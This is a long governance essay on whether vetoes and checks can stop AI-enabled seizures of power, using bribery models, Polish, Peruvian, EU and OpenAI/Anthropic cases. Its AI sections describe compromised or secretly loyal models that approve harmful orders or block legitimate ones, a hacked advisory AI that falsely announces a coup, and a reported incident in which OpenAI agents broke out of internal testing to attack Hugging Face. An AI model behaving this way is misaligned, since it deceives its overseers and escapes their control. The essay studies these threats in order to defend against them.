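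The poor expect 80 without checks and 100 × (1 − *q*) with them, where *q* is the chance of bribery. If *q* is 10%, they expect 90 with checks and vote to keep them. If it is 30%, they expect only 70 and vote to remove them. In this version of the model, voters remove checks whenever *q* exceeds the share of revenue that an unchecked president would keep, which is 20% here. When politicians care more about their own group, the rich can buy only part of the revenue and the formula for the threshold changes, but a higher chance of bribery still makes voters more likely to remove checks.

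The rich can therefore lose by becoming too good at bribery. They gain as *q* rises towards 20%, but once it passes that point, voters remove the checks and the rich can no longer buy anything.

Honest judges can change the result. If they prevent half of all bribes, a 30% chance of bribery falls to 15%, which is below the 20% threshold at which voters remove checks, so the voters in the example keep them. Judges who always discover bribery but take bribes themselves are much less useful. The rich then have to pay both the president and the judges, so they may buy less. But if politicians and judges care enough about money, the rich still buy everything, and the threshold stays at 20%.

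In the basic model, the legislator can only redirect money, but Acemoglu and colleagues obtained the same results in a version where the legislature can veto every part of policy. They acknowledge that the results depend on politicians caring about both money and their own group. If politicians cared only about money, the poor would never want to remove checks, because an unchecked president would give them nothing. If politicians cared only about their group, checks would make no difference.

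The evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. Acemoglu and colleagues draw on case studies of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela, where supporters of stronger presidents complained that a wealthy elite controlled politics. But the presidents did not argue that checks had made them cheaper to bribe. A working-paper version also used a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries. In countries where the elite seemed to have captured politics, poorer people and supporters of redistribution were more likely to favour letting the president close the legislature. But one of the paper's three ways of identifying such countries was whether they had already strengthened their presidents, which partly assumes the outcome the model is meant to explain.

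The model also ends after one round of policy. In it, an unchecked president keeps 20 and cannot cancel the next election. But Weyland counts the presidents who benefited from these three referendums among the six populist leaders who destroyed democracy. Voters who gave up checks in return for redistribution may have lost much more than the model allows. A leader with loyal AI forces would have even less reason to keep sharing the revenue.

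The model's idea that carries over best to AI is that how much it takes to buy off a veto holder depends on what the holder already has. An outside evaluator who needs the company's next contract to stay in business would be easy to influence. Secure funding and a long fixed term would give the evaluator more to lose by cooperating with a plotter. Unlike the money an unchecked president keeps, these benefits need not come from abusing the office.

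### The liberum veto in Poland-Lithuania

Poland-Lithuania is the best-known example of outsiders paying for a veto. From 1652, any one deputy could use the *liberum veto* to end a session of its parliament, the Sejm. There were well over a hundred deputies, so at least one was likely to accept a small bribe.

By the usual count, about 150 sessions of the Polish Sejm met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third of them passed no laws. Failures became much more frequent towards the end of that period. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only the session of 1736 passed any legislation.

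Foreign governments mostly paid to prevent change in Poland-Lithuania. Their envoys bribed deputies, or the great landowners whose followers sat in the Sejm, to block higher taxes, a larger army or an alliance with a rival. The army was limited to about 24,000 men after 1717, while neighbouring Prussia had about 80,000 by 1740. In 1744, when the Sejm was discussing a larger army, a deputy admitted in the chamber that he had taken Prussian money. His admission did not save the proposal, and the session ended without a law.

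In 1773 Russia, Prussia and Austria needed the Sejm to ratify their agreement to take almost a third of Poland-Lithuania's territory. Under the usual unanimity rule, one honest deputy could have blocked ratification. The Sejm therefore met as a confederation, a special form of assembly that decided by majority, while foreign troops were in the country and foreign money bought votes. The three powers had benefited from the unanimity rule when they wanted to prevent reform, but they avoided it when they needed the Sejm's consent.

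Historians dispute how much harm the veto itself did. Some consider it a main cause of the country's decline. Others see it as a symptom of feuds among the great landowners, who wrecked sessions for their own reasons and sometimes took foreign money to do what they already intended. The count of failed sessions also depends on whether it includes the many that ran out of time after prolonged obstruction, without a formal veto. The Sejm abolished the veto in 1791, and Russia invaded the next year, which suggests that military weakness had become at least as dangerous as the voting rule.

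The Sejm's history is strong evidence that outsiders will exploit a veto that is cheap to buy and held by many people, but weaker evidence about a small board with a narrow task. The Sejm's unanimity rule covered taxes, the army and every other law, so a foreign power could damage the whole state with one bribe. A veto over only changes to whom military AI obeys would let an outsider block much less.

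### When every reviewer depends on the same model

A plotter may not need to bribe any of the key-holders if they all use the same AI model to work out what an order would do. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail at once because they depend on the same thing.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a plotter has compromised the model, and that reviewers always follow a compromised model's advice to approve harmful orders. On average, at least 10% of harmful orders would then pass, however many reviewers a company or government added. If the model is sound, suppose each reviewer independently approves 20% of harmful orders, as in the earlier example. Overall, harmful orders would pass 28% of the time with one reviewer, 10.7% with three who must all agree, and 10.03% with five.

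Because the five reviewers rely on the same model, there is a 90% chance that they stop nearly every harmful order and a 10% chance that they stop none. An average of one harmful order in ten getting through hides how severe that failure would be. The shared model also limits how much a plotter would need to spend. If corrupting it costs $4 million, the plotter has no reason to spend $15 million on the key-holders. The corrupted model could also make them refuse legitimate orders.

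Forethought describes how people might come to depend on one model without anyone planning it. In one scenario, a military buys AI advice from several companies, but one system is better than the rest, so most officers use it. Conspirators hack the system, which then tells everyone at the same time that a coup has succeeded and has the army's support. Forethought also warns that if one project's AI designs most military systems in a hurry, it may reuse software in many of them, so that a few flaws would expose most of the force.

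Checks may also fail together when every overseer lacks the same ability. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, compares a central bank with a hypothetical superintelligent AI with limited authority to govern. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its leaders, compare inflation with the target and replace those who fail, so weakness in one check need not weaken the others. Rost argues that if the overseers could not understand the AI or judge its results, openness, questioning and punishment would all become less effective at once.

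This is a conceptual argument without data, and it concerns a single AI far more capable than any human institution. Rost does not claim that every safeguard would fail for this reason. For example, a single governing AI would also be a single point of failure, but having several AI systems check one another might reduce that danger.

The argument still matters for vetoes over less capable systems. Suppose a company board, a court and a legislative committee must all approve a new military model. They have different members and interests, so bribing all three would be expensive. But if none of them can tell whether the developer's safety evidence is sound, one misleading report could persuade all three to approve the model.

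### A committee that interprets the rules

Developers might try to prevent misuse by training AI systems to obey the law, but the law is sometimes unclear. Forethought considers three ways to settle such cases. An AI could follow what the author of its rules intended, but the author might have intentions that nobody else could infer from the text. It could interpret the text itself, but someone might exploit a loophole. Or developers could train it to predict how an official committee would interpret the rules and act on that prediction.

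The third way resembles how people rely on courts. But as Forethought warned, AI that deferred completely to a committee would let the committee stage a coup.

In the earlier example, a plotter who bribed three members of the five-person committee with $6 million could gain an army. He might not even have to bribe them. If the AI acts on a prediction of the committee's judgment, he could control the machines by altering that prediction without the members' knowledge.

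Forethought suggests that the AI could instead predict what the members would say if they were sane and acting in good faith. This would protect against an obviously bribed committee, but somebody would have to define good faith, and Forethought admits that this idea is less precise. It more firmly recommends testing the rules and the models extensively on strange and controversial cases before deployment. Another protection would be to let the committee forbid actions but never authorise them. A captured committee could then paralyse the forces, as a bribed deputy paralysed the Sejm, but could not send them to seize the capital.

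### Using several AI providers

The most direct remedy for a common-cause failure is to use models from different developers. Suppose each developer's model has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, and the models vote on whether an order may go ahead.

| Models and rule | Chance that compromised models can approve a harmful order | Chance that they can block a legitimate one |
|---|---|---|
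| One model | 10% | 10% |
| Two, both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Three, all must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three, any two must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

As with the key-holders, if several models must agree unanimously, an attacker has to capture all of them to force an approval but only one to block it. If three models decide by majority, the attacker has to capture two to do either, which is harder than capturing a single model that decides alone.

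These figures hold only if the models are compromised independently. If there were also a 5% chance that training data or software shared by all the models had compromised them all, the two-model rule would let a harmful order through about 6% of the time instead of 1%. Forethought makes a similar point about what it calls a balance of production, in which several companies supply a military's autonomous systems. Buying from three companies would achieve little if all three used the same project's AI to design their products, so Forethought wants different AI projects to supply the models that design and control the weapons.

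Using several providers protects an approval process better than it protects a fleet of weapons. A compromised model with one vote of three cannot approve anything alone. But a company that supplies a third of a country's combat drones controls those drones if its models are secretly loyal to it. Davidson thinks a tenth of a military can be enough for a coup. The other two thirds of the drones would have to recognise the attack and resist it, which could mean fighting in the capital.

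Using more providers would also mean that more companies hold dangerous technology that a foreign state might steal. Forethought, which would rather avoid a single national project, acknowledges that such a project could be more secure and reduce racing between developers. It also expects rising costs and faster AI progress to reduce the number of leading developers. If one developer gets far ahead, the others may be unable to detect a hidden loyalty in its models, and having several providers would then offer little protection.

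A person who reviews orders without using any AI would provide a different kind of independence. In the example with a 10% chance that the shared model is compromised, adding one such reviewer who approves 20% of harmful orders would cut the share that pass from about 10% to 2%. This person would be too slow to check everything and could judge only acts that people can understand unaided. For example, they could judge whether to add a name to the list of commanders, if they could reliably see whose orders the machines actually follow.

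## Do slow institutions invite leaders to bypass them?

A leader who cannot persuade or buy a veto holder may try to bypass the veto instead. People who want fewer vetoes often argue that the vetoes themselves push leaders into this. Their argument has five steps:

1. Veto holders block or delay something the leader wants to do.
2. A crisis makes waiting more costly.
3. The leader gets the same result another way, for instance by declaring an emergency.
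4. The public tolerates it.
5. The route stays open, and the leader or a successor uses it again.

Suppose an AI company's review board takes four weeks to approve each new model. When hackers attack the company's customers, the chief executive uses an emergency clause to deploy an unreviewed model that repairs the damage, and the staff are relieved. Six months later, the company is releasing most of its models under that clause, including one that obeys only him. This scenario is plausible, but any step in it might not happen. Most of the evidence comes from governments that declared states of emergency.

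### What makes governments declare emergencies

At the end of the Second World War, about 70% of countries had constitutions with explicit emergency provisions. According to *Contracting for Catastrophe*, the share had reached about 90% by 2000, and the accepted grounds for an emergency had also grown.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an index of these provisions in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018). Three of its six parts measure how easy an emergency is to declare: who can declare one, who must consent, and what grounds the constitution accepts. The other three measure the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score is better for the government.

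If needing others' consent restrains leaders, governments that need fewer consents should declare more emergencies. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018), Bjørnskov and Voigt found this pattern after natural disasters but not after political turmoil. The restraint therefore seems weakest in the crises a leader could most easily use to seize power. They also found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies more often than those with them, usually under ordinary laws. Leaving an emergency procedure out of the rules for AI might likewise not stop leaders from declaring emergencies.

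The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a better comparison, because nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. In *This time is different?* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency when doing so would give them more powers, while the ease of declaring one did not clearly predict whether they did. Other things being equal, a government that scored 0.1 higher on the powers it would gain had about 2.3 times the odds of declaring an emergency on any given day.

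In their estimates, a doubling of recorded infections also roughly doubled the odds of a declaration, which does not support their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Governments seem to have responded both to the danger and to the powers they could gain.

### Whether the extra powers help

The argument also assumes that a government without emergency powers would lose something valuable by waiting. In *Emergencies* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this using data on natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. They controlled for income, population and type of government, and compared disasters that affected similar numbers of people.

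More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers. A country one standard deviation higher on those powers (0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1) had about 16% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the relationship. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

The evidence does not fully support this explanation. If misuse of the powers caused the deaths, the relationship should have been clearer in years when governments had declared an emergency, but it was not. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may also have worse hospitals or less honest officials. The finding still counts against the assumption that more power saves lives, at least in floods and earthquakes. It is much weaker evidence about an attack by AI systems, where minutes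 might matter.

### Decrees and unlawful emergencies

Leaders often have more than one way to bypass a legislature. During the pandemic, Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees instead of declaring a state of emergency, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared how often governments with different alternative powers declared an emergency.

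| Type of government and powers gained in an emergency | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, few powers gained | 79% | 41% |
| Democracy, many powers gained | 79% | 60% |
| Autocracy, few powers gained | 18% | 45% |
| Autocracy, many powers gained | 57% | 20% |

Democracies with strong decree powers declared fewer emergencies, which suggests that their leaders used decrees instead. Autocracies that would gain few powers from an emergency showed the opposite pattern, so this substitution does not happen everywhere. Where it does, a new veto over emergency declarations might only lead to more decrees.

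A leader can also break the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or 13%, as unlawful. Emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. This is close to a direct test of the claim that extra vetoes lead leaders to bypass them, and it seems to support that claim.

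A simpler explanation, however, is that governments with more rules to follow have more rules to break. Suppose the presidents of two countries each declare an emergency with the approval of one chamber. If only the second country requires approval from two, only its president has broken the law, although both did the same thing. An earlier version of the study, the 2021 working paper *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, separated three kinds of violation: declaring an emergency unlawfully, breaking the rules during it, and keeping it going too long. If second chambers were also associated with more violations of rules unrelated to their consent, the case that leaders were bypassing them would be stronger.

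The working paper's finding about two-chamber legislatures is also based on only 97 emergencies that followed domestic events. Recessions and political turmoil were associated with more unlawful emergencies too, so a leader's difficulties outside the legislature may matter as much as its vetoes.

Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their constitutions in the full set of 853 cases. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that this pattern reversed during the pandemic. Countries with a stronger rule of law also had a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. Democracies may have broken more rules because their constitutions limit governments more tightly, which would fit either explanation.

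### What citizens accept

A leader who expects a public backlash has less reason to bypass the legislature. Several American experiments have measured that backlash, with conflicting results.

*When it comes to executive actions, Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns* (Christenson and Kriner, 2016) describes an experiment in which everyone read that President Obama had aggressively used unilateral power, and half also read that he had done so because of gridlock in Congress. Democrats strongly supported unilateral action and Republicans almost uniformly opposed it, with or without the gridlock explanation. The explanation increased support only among independents. In another experiment, 73% backed Obama's plan to cap student loan payments when he pursued it through legislation and 71% when he acted alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

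Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski found more resistance in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, where people reacted worse to policies a president imposed alone than to the same policies passed by Congress. But a president facing gridlock cannot choose legislation and can only act alone or leave things as they are. Reeves and Rogowski tested that choice with about 4,000 Americans in March 2018 in *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict, and Public Evaluations of Direct Presidential Action* (2020).

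All participants read that Congress had refused to pass an unnamed president's proposal on immigration, health insurance or sanctions against a foreign state. In one version, the president criticised Congress and policy stayed the same. In the other, he also changed the policy on his own. People rated the president lower when he acted alone. The drop was largest among those who opposed his policy, as expected, since he had imposed it on them. But ratings generally fell even among those who agreed with him, which is better evidence that people care about procedure.

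Naming the president may explain the difference between the two sets of results. People who read about Obama could judge him by his party, while people who read about an unnamed president had little to judge by except the policy and how he pursued it. Voters know their leader's name and party, so Christenson and Kriner's results are probably a better guide to a polarised country.

The pandemic does not seem to have made Americans more tolerant of executive power. Lowande and Rogowski (2021), in *Executive Power in Crisis*, surveyed more than 8,000 adults during the pandemic and found no evidence that its severity changed how people judged executive power. People also judged policies no differently when a president acted alone. Their partisan and ideological views predicted their answers well.

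These experiments suggest that an American leader who bypasses Congress on ordinary policy keeps most of his own supporters and gains little by complaining of gridlock. They don't show whether those supporters would accept a seizure of power, because none of them covered closing a legislature or sending troops to it.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020; published in *Comparative Politics* in 2021), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

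The increase is large in relative terms but may be small in absolute terms. Boese and colleagues found that about 2% of democracies that are not already declining begin to decline in a given year. If an emergency raised that risk by 75%, it would become 3.5%. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies define decline differently.

The estimate also depends on the method. The first edition of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%. In it, Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which may both be a symptom of a serious illness and make it worse. A violent rebellion, for example, could cause both an emergency and the collapse of a democracy. They controlled for economic development and inequality, but no study can control for everything that makes a country unstable.

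*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) reports that 86% of democratic declines that coincided with an emergency ended in collapse. In the study by Boese and colleagues, 77% of all completed declines ended in breakdown, with or without an emergency. Emergencies may therefore contribute less to the collapse of a declining democracy than the 86% figure suggests.

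*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* reaches a similar view by argument. It considers how terrorism could damage a democracy through emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, or populist politics, and tentatively favours the last two explanations.

The evidence that emergencies last is better. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in which constitutions specify how an emergency starts in more detail than how it ends. The United States has more than 40 national emergencies in force, the oldest dating from 1979. Congress can vote to end one, but it usually needs enough votes to override the president's veto. In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Congress voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution.

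### Peru in 1992

On 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Peru's Congress and reorganising the courts. Soldiers surrounded the Congress building and detained opposition politicians. Fujimori said that Congress and corrupt judges were obstructing his efforts to rescue the economy and defeat the Shining Path guerrillas.

Fujimori did face a legislature he could not control, since his party held fewer than a quarter of the seats in each chamber. In February 1992, Congress passed a law to tighten its supervision of presidential decrees and states of emergency. The political scientist Charles Kenney, in *Fujimori's Coup and the Breakdown of Democracy in Latin America* (2004), treats the lack of a majority as an important cause of the coup.

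But Congress had also given Fujimori much of what he asked for. In 1991 it let him legislate by decree for 150 days on security, employment and investment. He issued more than a hundred decrees. Congress repealed or amended some, especially those on security, but left most in force.

The fight against the Shining Path did not clearly require a coup either. Police captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in September 1992, five months after the coup, but the special unit that found him had begun its work in 1990, under the previous government.

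The later steps of the bypass argument fit Peru much better. The coup was popular, and the army obeyed Fujimori. Members of the dissolved Congress swore in his vice-president as a rival head of state, but this had no practical effect. Under foreign pressure, Fujimori held elections for a new assembly in November. The assembly wrote a constitution that created a single-chamber legislature and let him run for immediate re-election, and he stayed in power until 2000. He had removed vetoes over his future decisions as well as the measures he said Congress was blocking.

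### The frozen Russian assets

The European Union bypassed a veto in December 2025 without anyone seizing power. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it at Euroclear, a financial institution in Belgium. The freeze was part of sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have released the money by refusing. Hungary had delayed a renewal in January 2025 but had always agreed in the end.

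On 12 December 2025 the governments banned the return of the assets under a different legal basis, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets governments adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population, without a vote in the European Parliament. Twenty-five governments voted for the ban, and Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

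The change also reversed what happens if governments do nothing. Under the sanctions, the freeze would end unless every government agreed to continue it. The new regulation sets conditions for ending the ban but no six-month deadline, so the money stays frozen unless governments agree to release it, and one government's refusal no longer decides the outcome.

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the decision unlawful. The objection is serious, because a rule about economic difficulties seems a strange basis for what had been a foreign policy sanction. Supporters answered that returning the money would harm Europe's economy and help Russia continue the war. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow, and in early 2026 it challenged the regulation at the EU's General Court, arguing among other things that the decision required unanimity.

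The decision left the other vetoes and the courts in place, and no leader gained the power to stay in office or ignore a court. A week later, EU leaders failed to agree on using the assets for a loan to Ukraine, so they decided to borrow €90 billion instead and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost.

A bypass for a good purpose can still weaken a rule, because each use makes the next one easier to defend. Before the asset freeze, the EU had used Article 122 for energy measures in 2022 and for €150 billion of defence loans in 2025. The European Parliament challenged the loans in court because the procedure had left it out. A similar dispute arose over an American paper, "Emergency Powers for Good". Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, say it defends unlawful action by presidents with good aims.

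### Emergencies at the speed of AI

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein expects AI to make the problem much worse. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he argues that the rarity of emergencies has limited emergency powers more than the law has, since wars ended and crises passed. AI could help foreign attackers find weaknesses and strike infrastructure so often that the threat never recedes, which would justify permanent emergency powers.

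In his example, a foreign state uses AI to attack the power grid, banks or water treatment. Within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, and AI systems begin monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The danger passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues and can be used in the next crisis. Congress has had no time to react, and secrecy keeps Congress and the courts from learning the details. The president's own AI systems might judge whether a new emergency exists.

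Rozenshtein's account is a prediction, and it probably exaggerates how temporary emergencies used to be. By his own count, more than 40 are already in force in the United States. Most have little effect on daily life, but an emergency with constant surveillance would be very different. AI could also improve defences and make successful attacks rarer, which would weaken the justification for emergency powers.

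He also expects courts to defer to the president, with some exceptions. A major exception came after he wrote, in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law did not authorise tariffs that Trump had imposed under it the year before. Trump announced new tariffs the same day under another law, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The court therefore limited his power to impose tariffs but did not stop him from imposing them.

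Hadshar, the Forethought researcher interviewed by Qureshi, doubts that checks and balances, which developed over centuries among people working at human speed, will automatically keep working when a small group can direct a vast AI workforce. Even without an emergency, legislatures and courts could keep all their formal powers but act too late to stop such a group.

Suppose a court needs three months to decide whether a government agency may use AI to merge its records on every citizen. If the agency's AI systems can do a month of work in a day, they will have done more than seven years of work by the time the court rules. Judges could order the agency to delete the merged records, but by then it might have built many other systems on them. The agency would have bypassed the court without the first two steps of the argument, a veto that blocks it and a crisis.

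Hadshar argues that people may not resist an extreme concentration of power, even if almost all of them would lose from it. They may not notice in time, may be distracted by war or unemployment, or may accept a share of the new wealth. She recommends giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI systems, so that they, and not only the executive, can work faster. This would help a court read evidence, though judges would still need time to hear both sides.

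### Gridlock as cause or excuse

Leaders who bypass a legislature nearly always say that it obstructed them, as Fujimori did and as South Korea's president did in 2024, so their statements are poor evidence that gridlock was the cause. Leaders whom nobody was obstructing are a better test, because they should rarely need to bypass the legislature if gridlock is the main cause.

Some leaders have used emergency powers or decrees despite having a legislative majority. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had a parliamentary majority when he declared an emergency after the failed coup of 2016. According to Good Authority, his government then jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. Serbia's government had a comfortable majority in March 2020, when it banned gatherings of more than 100 people. It then argued that parliament therefore could not meet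 to confirm the state of emergency, although the constitution required that confirmation. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India as undeclared rule by decree, although the governing party had a majority in the lower house.

These cases show that leaders do not need gridlock to attempt a bypass, but gridlock may still make attempts more likely. Testing this would require comparing how often leaders with and without legislative majorities try one. The fairest comparison would be between leaders who narrowly won a majority and leaders who narrowly missed one, since they should be similar in other ways. If those who missed a majority bypassed the legislature much more often, obstruction would probably be part of the reason. Lührmann and Rooney compared democracies with and without emergencies, which cannot answer this question.

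A leader's conduct can also help show whether obstruction caused a bypass or was only an excuse for it. A leader frustrated by the refusal of one measure should ask for that measure, accept a reasonable compromise and stop once it is in force, while one who only needs an excuse will take powers unrelated to the dispute and keep them. The EU's decision covered the assets that Hungary could have released and little else, which suggests that the veto caused the bypass. By contrast, Fujimori had already received broad powers from Congress, and after the coup he changed the constitution to let him stay in office longer.

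Gridlock can also help a leader seize power when it is only an excuse. A leader who wanted more power from the start may still need the army and the public to accept the seizure. Years of visible deadlock could help persuade them, even though Christenson and Kriner found that, among Americans, a brief mention of gridlock swayed only independents.

A veto can be worth having even if some leaders bypass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 leaders want to do something abusive and would all succeed without a veto. The veto makes 60 give up, while 40 try another route and half of those succeed. Abuses fall from 100 to 20. But if leaders who bypass the veto also close the legislature, each success might do five times as much harm, and the total harm would be the same as without the veto. The type of bypass matters as much as its frequency. A lawful emergency procedure with few powers and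 a short time limit, such as Ackerman's, is less dangerous than one that lets a leader remove the veto holders.

AI companies could collect better evidence than exists for governments by recording how long each approval took, who used the clause for urgent cases, and what they did with it. If staff used the clause mostly when the review board had a long queue, faster reviews would probably reduce bypassing. Faster reviews would make little difference if the same two executives used the clause regardless of the queue, mostly to change their own access.

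## Can a veto holder be overruled or replaced? Two AI cases

A leader who cannot get around a veto may be able to replace or punish the person who holds it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to take him back. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its models, and the Pentagon shut it out of defence work. Although neither dispute was an attempted power grab, in both someone had a formal right to refuse something important about advanced AI, and the other side undid the refusal or punished it.

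### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its board could dismiss the chief executive of the business that built the models. Investors had no vote. The board's power rested on the company's legal documents, which required the directors to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the staff and the public almost no further explanation.

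After the board dismissed Altman, he could not lawfully return without its agreement, so the directors held a veto over his reinstatement. They used it on Sunday, when talks about his return failed and they appointed a new interim chief executive. The dismissal itself was not a veto, because it changed who ran the company rather than blocking a change.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held rights to much of its technology. Within hours of the new appointment, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman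 would return under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors who had removed him.

Microsoft's offer changed what would happen if the board kept refusing. The directors presumably wanted OpenAI to continue with the same staff and a different chief executive. After the letter, they could expect OpenAI to lose nearly all its staff and Altman to run much the same team at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might be true if destroying it stopped dangerous work, but Microsoft would have continued the work.

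Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Some were loyal to Altman, and many were angry that the board would not explain itself. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. The letter does not show which motive mattered most. But the threat was credible enough that the directors gave in without testing it.

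The employees had an unwritten veto like the one soldiers hold over a coup, but they used it to help a leader against his formal overseers. People who want to preserve human cooperation as a check on power should expect it to sometimes protect leaders in this way. Automation could remove the employees' veto, as it could the soldiers'. If AI systems did most of OpenAI's research and the board controlled them, it could dismiss a chief executive without fearing that the staff would leave. If the chief executive controlled them instead, he or she could ignore the dismissal.

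### What OpenAI's overseers can do now

Altman's removal and return prompted OpenAI to try to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. It first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed the company to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a version in which the nonprofit controls a new public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

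The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the resulting powers. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can also halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

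| Who holds the power | What they can do | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | Approve or refuse company actions on safety and security, and halt releases | Veto |
| Nonprofit board | Refuse a change to the company's mission or a sale of its material assets | Veto |
| Nonprofit board | Remove the company's directors | Reversal |
| California attorney general | Receive 21 days' notice of major changes in control, hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and go to court | Monitoring and reversal |

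The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the most influence while OpenAI still wanted their agreement to the restructuring. OpenAI must now give California's attorney general advance notice of certain changes. It does not need his consent, but the notice gives him time to ask a San Francisco court to intervene. Delaware's attorney general can also act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

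When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. There is now a little evidence from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony suggests that the veto works in ordinary cases, but it does not show what would happen if the committee refused something that Altman and most of the staff badly wanted.

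The committee would face that conflict with few resources of its own. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two groups that follow the restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff. As of September, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it does not need his permission. If Altman persuaded enough directors, they could lawfully weaken the committee.

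Another limit is that a veto over releases does not cover harm that happens before a release. It would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke out during internal testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but it could act on the earlier warning signs only if someone told it about them, and the company has not disclosed whether anyone did. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June and decided that they did not need to stop it.

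California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported that the suit names both the nonprofit and the company, and accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

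No court has tested these allegations. Bonta acted four months after the attack, and someone with the power to reverse an action usually has to wait until it has happened.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's power to refuse came from a contract. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used versions of Claude built for national security work, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic. That autumn it asked the company to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

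According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the contract's terms. It could refuse to change the contract, and perhaps sue if it learned of a breach. Unlike the second official in the earlier example, whose code is needed to start the AI forces, Anthropic had only the Pentagon's promise to ask for its consent.

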